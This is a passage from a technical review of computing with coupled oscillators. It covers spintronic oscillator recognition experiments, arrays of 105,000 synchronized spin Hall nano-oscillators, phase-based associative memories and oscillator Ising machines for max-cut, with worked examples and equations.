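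Romera and colleagues compared their experiment, which had 30 trained parameters, with software networks of various sizes. A conventional network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent accuracy when it had many parameters, but less than 65 per cent with 27. They conclude that oscillation and synchronization allow a small network to do more.

This comparison probably favors the oscillators. A software network of the kind described has 27 parameters only if its hidden layer contains a single neuron, so it must distinguish seven vowels using one number, while the oscillators received two. Of the oscillator system's 30 parameters, 26 were the weights and constants that produced A and B. The computer fitted these before training began, using a map of the frequencies at which the oscillators locked. Only the other four parameters, the currents, belonged to the oscillators themselves. It would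 be fairer to test a simple software classifier on the same two frequencies.

The locking in this experiment was injection locking, because the oscillators had no effect on the microwave sources. Wires also coupled the four oscillators, but the experimenters chose currents at which the oscillators did not synchronize with one another. In simulations, stronger coupling between the oscillators widened their locking ranges and improved recognition.

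### Recognizing a sequence through mutual synchronization

The same group later built a network in which the oscillators had to synchronize with one another. The idea comes from the hypothesis that the brain combines separate events or features into one thing when the neurons that respond to them briefly synchronize. Some synchrony theories of consciousness build on the same hypothesis.

In 2001 John Hopfield and Carlos Brody proposed a way for a network to recognize a sequence of events through synchronization. Each event starts a slow, steady change in the input to one neuron, and the changes proceed at different rates. All the neurons reach nearly the same frequency at some later moment only if the events come at the right intervals. They then synchronize and produce a strong joint signal. Small variations in timing do not prevent recognition, because the frequencies only have to fall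 within the locking range. Hopfield and Brody used 40 neurons to recognize the ten spoken digits.

Romera and colleagues tried the scheme with three tunnel junctions, coupled only by the microwave currents that the junctions sent through shared wires. The junctions synchronized when their frequencies came within 5 megahertz of one another. Each input was a sequence of three spikes, and each spike started a ramp in the current through one junction.

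In the published settings, the three oscillators synchronize at currents of 6.8, 6.2 and 6.0 milliamperes. The first oscillator's current rises from 4.9 milliamperes by 0.0025 a second, reaching its target in 760 seconds. The second falls from 7.51 by 0.00375 a second, which takes 349 seconds, and the third rises from 5.15 by 0.001875 a second, which takes 453 seconds. If the second spike comes 412 seconds after the first, and the third comes 308 seconds after the first, all three currents reach their targets at about 760 seconds. If the second spike came 100 seconds late, its oscillator's current would be 0.375 milliamperes off target at that moment.

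When the oscillators synchronized, their combined output power was greater than the sum of their separate outputs. In one trial, the combined power peaked at 0.743 microwatts, while the three disconnected oscillators together produced 0.43 microwatts at the same currents. The experimenters counted a sequence as recognized if the power reached 0.608 microwatts and the three frequencies were equal.

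The data set consisted of invented spike sequences. The delays between spikes were calculated from the formants of four spoken vowels, and the experimenters scaled them by hand to suit the equipment. The sequences were described as coming from three neurons of a mouse presented with Cheddar, Stilton, Brie or Cheshire cheese, with ten samples of each.

The network was trained on one cheese at a time and then tested on all forty samples. When trained on Cheddar, it recognized nine of the ten Cheddar samples and accepted no samples of the other cheeses. When trained on Brie, it recognized all ten Brie samples but also accepted three Stilton samples. Across the four cheeses, 94 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 93.3 per cent for a perceptron (a very simple software network) with the same number of adjustable parameters.

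The two scores differ by about two answers out of 160. A network that never recognized anything would score 75 per cent, because three-quarters of the samples came from the wrong cheese. Performance also seems to have been measured on the training samples, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would handle new sequences. When Romera and colleagues simulated noisier data, ideal oscillators did better than the perceptron with moderate variation in spike times and worse with large variation.

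Each recognition took many minutes, even though the oscillators completed hundreds of millions of cycles per second. Romera and colleagues expect that faster ramps could cut this to tens of nanoseconds. The experiment is valuable mainly because recognition depended on mutual synchronization.

### An array of 105,000 oscillators

Larger networks of synchronized oscillators have mostly used constrictions. *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* (2023) reports complete synchronization in chains of up to 21 constrictions. Longer chains, of up to 50, could also produce a single signal, but it was weaker and less regular. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to heat and manufacturing differences. The record for a two-dimensional array was 64 constrictions.

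Behera and colleagues, in Johan Åkerman's laboratory at the University of Gothenburg, raised the number of oscillators to 105,000. They strengthened the coupling between oscillators by placing constrictions 10 nanometres wide only 24 nanometres apart, centre to centre. An oscillator's frequency changes with temperature, so they also limited heating by using a tungsten-tantalum alloy that needs less current and a silicon base that carries heat away. The largest array had 700 rows of 150 constrictions and measured about 17 by 4 micrometres.

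The evidence for synchronization came mainly from the microwave output. Every array produced a single sharp frequency peak, although a few showed several peaks when the current was just above the threshold. Unsynchronized oscillators would produce many peaks or one broad one, because each would run at a slightly different frequency. Theory also predicts that the peak's width is inversely proportional to the number of synchronized oscillators, because their random disturbances average out. The total power is predicted to grow in proportion to that number. Measurements on arrays of different sizes matched both predictions well.

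Behera and colleagues also scanned the arrays with a laser, whose scattered light reveals the strength of the spin waves. The whole area of the largest array was active, though the waves were weaker towards the two short edges, where they escape into the surrounding film. These scans did not measure phase, and the laser spot was 300 nanometres wide, so it covered about a hundred constrictions at a time. The measurements are strong evidence that the great majority of the oscillators ran together, but could not have revealed a few that did not.

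The sharpest signal came from a smaller array of 48,750 constrictions, each 20 nanometres wide. The array ran at 26.2 gigahertz with a linewidth of 25.3 kilohertz (the width of the signal's peak). The frequency is about a million times the linewidth, a record for spintronic oscillators. Wider constrictions have less phase noise because more of the magnetic film takes part in each oscillation.

The work appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology* in July 2026, with a measurement of how quickly the arrays synchronize. According to Shaastra's *In sync with the future* (2026), an array of 100 oscillators took about 10 nanoseconds and the full array of 105,000 took about 45. At 26 gigahertz, 45 nanoseconds is roughly 1,200 cycles. The nine-oscillator vanadium dioxide network settled in far fewer cycles, but each of its cycles lasted half a millisecond.

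The synchronized arrays have not yet processed any information, although a press release from IIT Bhubaneswar (2026), where Behera now works, describes them as able to do so extremely quickly. All the constrictions share one current and have the same fixed spacing, so there is no way to enter a problem, and a single shared rhythm cannot represent different answers. Åkerman told Shaastra that the arrays "are not yet computers" and that the next challenge is to make the interactions between oscillators programmable.

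### Towards programmable arrays

One way to control the coupling is to change the spin waves that carry it. Kumar, Chaurasiya and colleagues (2024), in *Spin wave-driven variable-phase mutual synchronization in spin Hall nano-oscillators*, studied two constrictions 500 nanometres apart. As they raised the current, the pair first synchronized almost in phase. At higher currents the electrical signal nearly vanished, although laser measurements showed both constrictions still oscillating strongly. Their phases had moved apart, so their voltages largely cancelled.

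The measured phase difference rose from near zero at 0.60 milliamperes to 106 degrees at 0.685, then fell back towards zero at 0.80. The true maximum was probably larger, because the experimenters had to lock both constrictions to a reference signal to measure the phases, and this pulled their phases closer together. Simulations without that signal gave a peak about one and a half times as high.

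The method is not yet predictable enough for a large machine. Kumar and colleagues tested 11 pairs with spacings between 200 and 560 nanometres. In every pair, the signal disappeared over a range of currents, but the position of that range did not depend on the spacing in any clear way. An engineer might therefore have to calibrate every pair separately.

Local voltages may give finer control than a current that flows through every oscillator. In the talk abstract *Nanosecond phase ordering in ultra-large arrays of beyond 100,000 spin Hall nano-oscillators*, Akerman reports using spin waves and a voltage that alters the film's magnetic properties to set both the sign and the phase of a coupling. An oscillator Ising machine would need this, because some pairs in an optimization problem should agree and others should differ. In *Scalable and programmable spin Hall nano-oscillator arrays for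 unconventional computing*, Kumar (2026) describes another way to adjust oscillators individually, using memristive gates, which keep their setting after the control signal ends. Neither abstract reports a computation by one of the very large arrays.

Raj, Richter and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to recognition in *Reconfigurable Multistate MRAM Synapses with Vortex STNO based Neurons*, putting eight magnetic memory cells and one vortex oscillator on a chip. The cells act as adjustable connections. Each has a high and a low resistance, so eight in parallel give nine possible connection strengths. Their currents add up in the oscillator, and its response serves as the output of an artificial neuron.

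Raj and colleagues report 99.76 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 78.14 per cent on a standard set of small colour photographs. These figures come from simulations of a much larger network based on the measured devices. The design does not use synchronization, and the chip has only one oscillator.

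## Storing and recalling patterns in phases

Romera and colleagues' spintronic networks classified inputs, whereas an associative memory returns a whole stored pattern. The user enters a damaged version, such as a letter with some pixels wrong, and the memory settles on the nearest stored pattern. In 1982 John Hopfield described the best-known design, a network of two-valued units in which each stored pattern is a resting state and nearby states move towards it. Networks of oscillators can work the same way, using phases to represent the patterns.

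Suppose the patterns are images of N black or white pixels. Each pixel gets one oscillator, and all the oscillators have the same natural frequency. The oscillators for black pixels (+) should end up in phase with one another and half a cycle away from those for white pixels (−).

Only phase differences matter, so an image and its negative are the same state. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich (2000), in *Pattern Recognition Via Synchronization in Phase-Locked Loop Neural Networks*, consider this an advantage, since the negative is no longer a separate, unwanted memory. Heger and Krischer (2016), in *A robust autoassociative memory with coupled networks of Kuramoto-type oscillators*, see it as a flaw because the phases don't show which of the two images the network has recalled. Choosing one oscillator as a reference removes the ambiguity. Todri-Sanial, Carapezzi and colleagues (2021), in *How Frequency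 Injection Locking Can Train Oscillatory Neural Networks to Compute*, read an oscillator as 0 if it is in phase with the reference and as 1 if it is half a cycle away.

### The Hebbian rule

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. The engineering version sets the coupling Jᵢⱼ between oscillators i and j by comparing their two pixels in every stored pattern:

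Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

Here ξᵢ is +1 if pixel i is black and −1 if it is white, and the sum runs over the stored patterns. A pattern in which the two pixels match adds 1/N to the coupling, and one in which they differ subtracts 1/N. With φᵢ for an oscillator's phase relative to the common rhythm, the network then follows a version of Kuramoto's equation:

dφᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ)

A negative coupling again favours antiphase. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, explain why the phases settle by means of an energy. Counting each pair once, it is

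E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ cos(φⱼ − φᵢ)

Each phase changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of E with respect to that phase, so dE/dt = −Σ(dφᵢ/dt)². This is never positive, so E decreases until the phases stop changing. When every phase is 0 or 180 degrees, E is the Ising energy that optimization machines try to minimize. The argument requires equal natural frequencies and couplings that are the same in both directions.

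Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich proved a similar result for networks of phase-locked loops, standard circuits that adjust an oscillator to follow an input. Their theorem covers three of the four usual waveforms, but not the sawtooth. It guarantees that the network locks into some pattern of phases, but not necessarily the right one.

### Recalling one pattern with four oscillators

Let the stored pattern be + + − −. Oscillators 1 and 2 have a coupling of +1/4, as do 3 and 4, and the other four pairs have −1/4. Now suppose the second pixel is wrong, so the input is + − − −. The obvious starting phases are 0, 180, 180 and 180 degrees. But then every phase difference is 0 or 180 degrees, every sine is zero, and nothing moves. This equilibrium is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, and in a real device noise would soon end it. In a calculation, oscillator 2 has to start slightly off its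 wrong phase, say at 170 degrees:

dφ₂/dt = ¼ sin(−170°) − ¼ sin(10°) − ¼ sin(10°) = −0.13

Oscillator 2's phase falls at 0.13 radians per unit of time, while the other three each advance at 0.043. If d is the error of oscillator 2 relative to the others, the equations reduce to dd/dt = −sin d. The error takes 2.4 units of time to fall from 170 to 90 degrees and another 2.4 to reach 10. The energy drops from −0.01 towards −1.5. The phases end at 42.5, 42.5, 222.5 and 222.5 degrees, which represent the pattern + + − −.

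The order parameter r is 0 in this final state, so researchers measure recall by the overlap, which is r calculated after adding 180 degrees to the phase of every oscillator that should be −. Here the overlap rises from 0.51 to 1.

With a single stored pattern, nearly every starting state leads to it. The network corrects the error but has nothing to choose between.

### Why a second pattern causes trouble

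If the same four oscillators also store + − + −, the two patterns' contributions cancel for all but two pairs. Oscillators 1 and 4 have a coupling of −1/2, as do 2 and 3. The oscillators in each pair settle half a cycle apart, but no coupling fixes the angle between the two pairs. The network is in the first pattern when oscillators 1 and 2 are in phase, and in the second when they are half a cycle apart. Every angle in between has the same energy as the two patterns, so noise can move the network gradually from one memory to the other.

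Heger and Krischer describe the same problem in larger networks, where such lines of states connect every pair of stored patterns. The phases quickly come close to the right pattern and then drift, so the operator has to read them soon after recall. According to Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, the exact patterns become unstable when more than two are stored.

Takashi Nishikawa, Ying-Cheng Lai and Frank Hoppensteadt found a remedy in 2004. They added a second influence between every pair of oscillators, which depends on twice the phase difference:

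(ε/N) Σⱼ sin 2(φⱼ − φᵢ)

The constant ε sets the strength of this term, which favours phase differences of 0 and 180 degrees equally. In the four-oscillator example, the angle x between oscillators 1 and 2 now obeys dx/dt = −ε sin 2x. Any angle below 90 degrees shrinks to 0, which is the first pattern, and any angle between 90 and 180 degrees grows to 180, which is the second.

If the extra term is too strong (ε above 1/2 in this example), all eight distinguishable four-pixel patterns become stable, including the six unstored ones, and the memory returns a damaged input unchanged. Unlike second-harmonic injection, this term acts between the oscillators, so the synchronization stays mutual. However, it may be hard to build, and Heger and Krischer list its physical implementation as unknown.

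### How many patterns fit

Each stored pattern contributes to the forces on the phases in proportion to its overlap with the current state. The nearest pattern contributes most, but the others' small contributions add up and spoil recall when too many patterns are stored.

The number of patterns a network can store depends on whether a few wrong pixels are acceptable. For large networks and random patterns, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti give Hopfield's network a capacity of 0.138N with small errors, against 0.042N for oscillators with the plain Hebbian rule, or 138 patterns against 42 for a thousand units. If recall has to be perfect, Hopfield's network holds about N/(4 ln N) patterns, or 36 for a thousand units, while the plain oscillator network holds two.

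With the added term, the error-free capacity becomes 2ε²N/ln N, which grows with N at the same rate as Hopfield's figure. For a thousand oscillators with ε = 0.25, it is 18 patterns. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti tested networks of this size holding ten random patterns and found almost no stable states other than the stored ones.

These figures are for two-valued pixels, but phases can also represent shades of grey. The cosine of the desired phase difference then replaces the product ξᵢξⱼ in the Hebbian rule. In a simulation by Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, a network of 250 × 250 oscillators stored two grey images and removed the noise from a corrupted copy of one. An early design by Aoyagi, in *A Network of Oscillators for Retrieving Phase Information*, also used amplitude, so an oscillator could be silent.

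*Cross-Frequency Coupling Increases Memory Capacity in Oscillatory Neural Networks* (2022) takes its ratio of rhythms from the brain. Its model can store more than earlier models when the ratio matches that between gamma-band rhythms and the slower theta rhythm in the hippocampus and cortex. The match is suggestive but weak evidence that the brain stores memories in this way.

### Higher-order coupling and honeycombs

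Another way to raise capacity is to let oscillators interact in groups larger than pairs. A stored pattern lowers the energy in proportion to the square of its overlap with pairwise coupling, and can lower it in proportion to the fourth power with coupling among four oscillators at a time. If the right pattern has an overlap of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, the right pattern lowers the energy 9 times as much as the wrong one in the first case and 81 times as much in the second.

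In *Higher-Order Kuramoto Oscillator Network for Dense Associative Memory*, Nägerl and Berloff (2025) combine the two kinds of coupling. They calculate that the time before noise destroys a recalled memory grows exponentially with the number of oscillators. Such a network is again hard to build physically, because a thousand oscillators contain about 41 billion groups of four and a machine cannot have a separate component for each.

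*Oscillator-Based Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Ogranovich, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses only pairwise coupling but arranges the oscillators in a chain of rings, like a strip of honeycomb. A ring of six oscillators has three stable states, because the phases can all be equal or can advance by 60 degrees per oscillator in either direction. Ten such rings have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, stable states, and they need fewer than 60 oscillators because neighbouring rings share some. The paper proves that the range of damage from which each state can recover stays above a fixed minimum as the network grows. An earlier version, *Oscillatory Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2025), shows that the network has no other stable locked states that could act as false memories.

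The figure of 59,049 is not directly comparable to Hopfield's 0.138N. Hopfield's figure counts arbitrary patterns that the user chooses, whereas the honeycomb's wiring fixes its stable states in advance, and a formula then assigns binary patterns to them. Ogranovich and colleagues have so far checked the locking in simulations of charge-density-wave oscillators, another solid-state type.

### One shared medium instead of N² wires

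The Hebbian rule generally needs a coupling for every pair of oscillators. The network of 250 × 250 pixels would have nearly two billion. In 1999 Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich proposed a way round this, which they set out in full in a patent. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich, in *Oscillatary neurocomputers with dynamic connectivity*, connect each oscillator only to a common medium, such as a conductor, and give every oscillator a different natural frequency Ωᵢ. An outside signal a(t) multiplies all the couplings at once:

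dθᵢ/dt = Ωᵢ + ε a(t) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The coupling strength ε is small here. If a(t) is constant and two oscillators have different frequencies, the faster one keeps lapping the slower one. Each speeds the other up for half of every lap and slows it down for the other half, so the effects average out and the pair is effectively uncoupled.

Now let a(t) = cos(Dt), where D is the frequency difference between oscillators i and j. The signal changes sign each time the faster oscillator gains half a cycle on the slower one, so their effects on each other no longer cancel. If φ is the amount by which an oscillator's phase has shifted from Ωt, the average influence of oscillator j on oscillator i is (ε/2) sin(φⱼ − φᵢ), which has the same form as a direct coupling. All other pairs remain unconnected as long as none has the same frequency difference.

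Four oscillators with frequency offsets of 0, 1, 4 and 6 meet this condition. Their six differences are:

| Pair | Frequency difference | Coupling needed for + + − − |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | + |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | + |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | − |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | − |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | − |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | − |

The signal that stores the pattern is therefore

a(t) = ½(cos t + cos 2t − cos 3t − cos 4t − cos 5t − cos 6t)

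This gives every pair its earlier coupling of +1/4 or −1/4, multiplied by ε. To enter a damaged pattern, the operator applies a signal made from that pattern alone, then switches to the signal for the stored patterns. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich used this method to recall images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 in a simulation of 60 oscillators.

Using fewer wires requires a wider range of frequencies. N oscillators form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own frequency difference. If the frequencies are whole multiples of some smallest spacing, the largest difference must be at least N(N − 1)/2 spacings. Four oscillators need at least six spacings, and the offsets 0, 1, 4 and 6 achieve this minimum. With a spacing of 1 kilohertz, a thousand oscillators would need a range of at least 499.5 megahertz. Reducing the spacing does not help much, because the coupling must then be weaker for the unwanted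 effects to average out, which slows recall.

Each oscillator in this scheme keeps roughly its own frequency, and the stored pattern lies in the shifts φ. The oscillators influence one another but do not settle on a common frequency, so they are not mutually synchronized and would not satisfy a synchrony theory that requires a shared rhythm.

Heger and Krischer's design partly restores a shared rhythm. It uses two identical networks, and each oscillator has a partner of the same frequency in the other network. A pixel is + if the partners are in phase and − if they are half a cycle apart. This also distinguishes an image from its negative. Each network's signals generate the modulation for the other, so the design needs no outside source. The number of connections grows as N times the number of stored patterns.

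Heger and Krischer simulated 49 pairs with three stored images. The frequencies spanned 1,958 spacings, above the minimum of 1,176. Recall succeeded in every trial with up to 11 randomly chosen wrong pixels and failed in 5.6 per cent of trials with 16. Random trials can miss rare failures, though. A mathematical bound guaranteed recall only up to six errors, and when they placed seven errors in the most harmful positions, recall failed for all 120 such inputs.

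### What researchers have built

Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich's patent describes a circuit of five phase-locked loops with frequencies in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5. A signal at frequency 3 linked the first loop with the fourth and the second with the fifth, as the theory predicts. A signal at 2 linked the first, third and fifth loops, and the second with the fourth. Because the loop frequencies are evenly spaced, one signal connects several pairs, so the circuit could not have set each coupling separately. A signal at 1 should have linked all five in a chain, but the patent reports no communication and gives no reason. The experiment demonstrated selective linking but did not test pattern recall.

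Hölzel and Krischer (2011), in *Pattern recognition with simple oscillating circuits*, implemented the 1999 scheme with electrical oscillators. The oscillators carried out the recall dynamics, but Heger and Krischer note that a computer generated the coupling signal and calculated the phase shifts afterwards.

Todri-Sanial and colleagues returned to coupling vanadium dioxide oscillators directly, using oscillators with natural frequencies of about 700 kilohertz. They injected a second-harmonic signal through a transistor in each oscillator, and this signal sets the common frequency, as in the max-cut experiments. Their pattern-recognition results come from circuit simulations.

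A memory that can learn also needs couplings that an operator can change. *A Scalable Oscillatory Neural Network Architecture Using Analog Resistive Memory* (Choi, van Bodegraven and colleagues, 2025), from IBM's Zurich laboratory and Eindhoven University of Technology, describes using resistive memory cells for these couplings. Each cell contains a layer of hafnium oxide with a thin filament where oxygen atoms are missing. Voltage pulses set the cell's resistance to one of many levels by redistributing oxygen in the neighbouring layer, and the cell keeps that level afterwards.

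Using such a cell between oscillators creates two problems. Large voltage swings in the oscillators can change the stored resistance, so recalling a memory could damage it. The resistance also varies with the voltage across the cell, so the coupling during a cycle may differ from the programmed value. Choi and colleagues report demonstrating associative memory and optimization on a hardware prototype, but their conference abstract gives neither the number of oscillators nor a recall rate. The cells are very small, which makes dense wiring more practical, but the number needed for a fully connected network still grows with the square of N.

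## How coupled phases solve an optimization problem

The designer of an associative memory knows the patterns in advance and chooses couplings that make them stable. In optimization, the problem fixes the couplings, and the machine has to find the pattern with the lowest energy.

### Turning max-cut into an energy

In the 1920s the physicist Ernst Ising studied a model of magnetism in which every atom points either up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). The Ising energy of an arrangement is

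H = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum takes each pair once. A pair with a positive coupling J lowers the energy by agreeing, and a pair with a negative J lowers it by disagreeing.

In max-cut, s shows which of the two groups a node belongs to, and every link has J = −1. A link inside a group then adds 1 to the energy, and a link between the groups subtracts 1, so

H = (number of links) − 2 × (number of links cut)

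and the largest cut has the lowest energy. If the links have different weights, J is minus the weight.

*Experiments with an oscillator based Ising machine* (Roy and Ulmann, 2025) illustrates this with a graph of five nodes and six links. Nodes 1, 2 and 5 form a triangle, and nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 form a square that shares the side between nodes 2 and 5. No division can cut all six links, because two corners of a triangle always fall in the same group. Putting nodes 2 and 4 in one group and nodes 3 and 5 in the other cuts all four sides of the square, and node 1 adds one more cut whichever group it joins. With five links cut, the energy is 6 − 10 = −4, the lowest possible. Physicists call such a network frustrated, because no arrangement puts every linked pair in opposite groups.

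There are only 16 ways to divide five nodes, but about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide a hundred, and no known method quickly finds the best division of every large graph. Engineers can rewrite many other hard problems, such as vehicle routing, as Ising energies, so a machine that reliably lowered H would have many uses.

### The oscillator Ising machine

An oscillator Ising machine is a network of coupled oscillators whose phases settle towards a low Ising energy. In *OIM*, Tianshi Wang and Jaijeet Roychowdhury of the University of California, Berkeley, describe it with this equation:

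dθᵢ/dt = −K Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − Kₛ sin 2θᵢ

The first term is the coupling already used for associative memory, with overall strength K. The second, with strength Kₛ, is the effect of second-harmonic injection, in which every oscillator receives the same signal at twice the network's frequency. Each oscillator's phase θ is measured relative to a steady rhythm at half the signal's frequency. The second term pushes an oscillator back toward 0 or 180 degrees if it strays slightly from either, and away from 90 or 270 degrees if it is near either. An uncoupled oscillator therefore settles at 0 degrees, which stands for s = +1, or 180 degrees, which stands for s = −1.

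Delaying the injected signal by half its cycle shifts both stable phases by 90 degrees. *A Multi-Stage Potts Machine based on Coupled CMOS Ring Oscillators* (Gonul and Taskin, 2025) uses this shift in a simulated design that colours graphs with four colours. The design first solves max-cut for the whole graph, which splits it into two groups. It then solves max-cut within each group, with the stable phases shifted in one group.

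The phase equation lowers the energy

E = −K Σ Jᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − (Kₛ/2) Σ cos 2θᵢ

where the first sum again takes each pair once. E never rises, for the same reason as in an associative memory. Its slope with respect to θᵢ is K Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Kₛ sin 2θᵢ, which is exactly −dθᵢ/dt, so the phases move downhill until they stop.

When every phase is 0 or 180 degrees, cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) equals sᵢsⱼ and cos 2θᵢ equals 1. The energy is then K times H minus a constant, so injection does not change which answer is best. But the phases might stop between 0 and 180 degrees, or at a two-valued answer that is not the best, and either can happen in a network of three oscillators.

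### Three oscillators that repel one another

Suppose each pair in a triangle has J = −1. Of the eight ways to assign +1 and −1 to the three oscillators, six put two oscillators in one group and one in the other, which cuts two links, the most possible. The other two put all three in the same group. A random guess is therefore right 75 per cent of the time, so the triangle is useful as an illustration but not as a test of performance.

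Without injection, the oscillators settle 120 degrees apart. Each of the three cosines is then −1/2, and the coupling energy (the first part of E) is −1.5K. The best two-group answer has a coupling energy of only −K, because two pairs contribute −K each and the third contributes +K. The oscillators reach a lower energy than any valid answer, but their equally spaced phases do not show which two nodes belong together. *An Electronic Ising Machine* (2025) notes more generally that the continuous energy and the two-valued one may have different minima.

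Injection can make the two-group answer stable. Put oscillators 1 and 2 at 0 degrees and oscillator 3 at 180, then move oscillator 1 forward by a small angle x and oscillator 2 back by x. Three influences now act on oscillator 1:

- Oscillator 2 is 2x away and pushes it further forward at a rate of 2Kx.
- Oscillator 3 repels it from the other side and pushes it back at Kx.
- The injected signal pushes it back at 2Kₛx.

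Together these give dx/dt = (K − 2Kₛ)x. The disturbance dies out only if Kₛ is greater than K/2. With weaker injection, the phases settle between the positions that coupling and injection would each produce alone. At Kₛ = K/4, for example, oscillators 1 and 2 settle about 96 degrees apart.

The same calculation works for the worst answer, with all three oscillators at 0 degrees. Both neighbours now push oscillator 1 forward, at a combined rate of 3Kx, so this answer is stable only if Kₛ is greater than 1.5K. When Kₛ is between K/2 and 1.5K, the six best answers are stable and the two worst are not. Above 1.5K, all eight are stable, and the starting phases determine which one the network reaches.

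The worst answer is then a local minimum, a state with higher energy than the best state but lower energy than every state close to it. The phases can only move to lower energy, so they cannot leave it. Injection has to be strong enough to force the phases into two groups, but weak enough for the coupling to break up bad groupings.

Larger networks may have no setting that does both perfectly. Bashar, Lin and Shukla (2023), in *Stability of Oscillator Ising Machines*, examined a graph with 20 nodes and 152 links, and calculated the stability of all 2²⁰ assignments (about a million) with K fixed at 1. The best cut contains 90 links, and 22 assignments achieve it. They then simulated the network at three injection strengths:

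| Kₛ | Stable assignments | Result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | No valid answer |
| 0.8 | Some of the best, and some that cut 88 or 89 links | All 50 runs cut 88 to 90 links |
| 1.5 | All 22 of the best, and many worse ones | None of 50 runs found a best cut |

The strongest injection made every best answer stable, but the network never reached any of them because the injection also created so many local minima. At 0.8 the machine was biased, because it could settle into some of the best answers but not others.

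Theory offers limited help in choosing the injection strength. In *Mean-Field Oscillator Ising Machines*, Venkatakrishnan, Emerick and colleagues (2026) analyzed the limit of a very large network in which every pair has the same coupling. They found that only two-valued states can be stable at almost every setting, and simulations of some large random networks are consistent with this. A two-valued state provides an answer, but Allibhoy and Pasqualetti point out that there is still no general guarantee of its quality. They also report that giving different oscillators different injection strengths often leads to lower energies.

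According to Gonul and Taskin, coupling that is too strong can stop ring oscillators from oscillating, and injection that is too strong distorts their waveforms until their phases can't be read.

### Noise and gradual change

Noise can raise a network's energy enough to move it out of a local minimum. If random disturbances of constant strength act on all the phases, the network eventually visits each state with a probability density proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the strength of the noise. In the triangle, the worst answers have 4K more energy than the best. The density at a best answer is therefore about 7 times that at a worst one when T = 2K, and about 3,000 times when T = K/2.

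Weak noise therefore strongly favours good answers, but it takes much longer to free a stuck network. The usual compromise is annealing, which starts with strong noise and gradually reduces it. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets atoms settle into a more orderly arrangement.

Gradually raising the injection strength Kₛ can help even without noise. Suppose the three oscillators in the triangle start at 5, 10 and 15 degrees. If Kₛ is 2K from the start, all three settle at 0 degrees, which is the worst answer. If Kₛ rises slowly from zero, the oscillators first push one another about 120 degrees apart. Two of them then move closer together as Kₛ increases, and they meet when it reaches K/2. This is one of the best answers, and the network stays there as Kₛ rises to 2K.

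The opposite schedule holds Kₛ fixed and raises K. At first the injection dominates, and each oscillator settles into the nearer of its two phases, whatever its neighbours do. As K grows, poor answers become unstable. With Kₛ = 3, the triangle's worst answer becomes unstable when K passes 2, while the best answers remain stable until K reaches 6. Wang and Roychowdhury simulated this kind of schedule, raising K from 0 to 5 with Kₛ = 3, on the ring of eight nodes that Dutta and colleagues later used for their vanadium dioxide machine. Both of Wang and Roychowdhury's published runs, one with noise and one without, reached the maximum cut of 10 links out of 12.

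For larger problems, they increased both K and the noise over the run while repeatedly raising and lowering Kₛ, a schedule they chose by trial and error. Each time Kₛ falls, the phases can leave their two groups and shift to another arrangement. *Statistical Landscape Exploration and Weak-Field Defects in Selective Oscillator Ising Machines* (2026) instead uses four rounds, each with less noise and stronger injection than the one before.

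Gradually raising the injected signal greatly helped Dutta and colleagues' vanadium dioxide machine but not Maher and colleagues' machine, so it is unclear how much the schedule matters in practice.

### Why real oscillators need not follow the equation

The phase equation assumes that all the oscillators have the same natural frequency. *OIM* shows that if oscillator i runs faster than the common frequency by δᵢ, the energy gains a term that tilts it steadily along θᵢ. A slight tilt moves the minima a little, but a steep one removes them, and the oscillator then drifts downhill without ever locking. Wang and Roychowdhury suggest tuning every oscillator to the same frequency before each run.

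The injected signal can also drift. Sica and Taskin (2026), in *ROA-Based Subharmonic Injection Locking for Oscillator-Based Ising Machines*, simulated a 324-node max-cut problem in which small oscillators on the same chip supplied the signal. Under normal conditions the cut was 94.3 per cent as large as one found by good software. A 5 per cent change in supply voltage made injection locking fail, and the figure fell to 78.4 per cent.

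The phase-only model also leaves out changes in amplitude. Sun, Burns and Huang (2025), in *General Oscillator-Based Ising Machine Models with Phase-Amplitude Dynamics and Polynomial Interactions*, give a model in which both phase and amplitude can vary. They prove that its energy never rises either, so variable amplitude need not stop the method from working.

The shape of the waveform can cause more serious trouble. The effect of one oscillator on another depends on the waveform it sends and on how sensitive the receiver's phase is at each point in its cycle. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Coupling Restores Ising Phase Dynamics in Physical Oscillator Networks*, calculated the result for general oscillators with weak coupling. Instead of the sine in the phase equation, it usually contains something closer to

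sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) + c cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

plus similar terms at higher harmonics. The sine term pushes the two oscillators in opposite directions, while the cosine term pushes both in the same direction. No energy has slopes that match the cosine term, so the proof that E never rises no longer applies. A network can have exactly the right couplings and still not follow the Ising equation.

In the triangle's best answer, a positive c slows the odd oscillator by 2cK, as if it had a lower natural frequency, and does not change the speed of the other two. Tuning the oscillators beforehand cannot fix this, because which one slows down depends on the answer.

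The size of c varies greatly between circuits. The values that Cheng and colleagues extracted from circuit simulations give about 0.58 for the main component of a ring oscillator, a loop of three logic gates that each invert their input. For an oscillator made with a coil and a capacitor, c is about 0.02.

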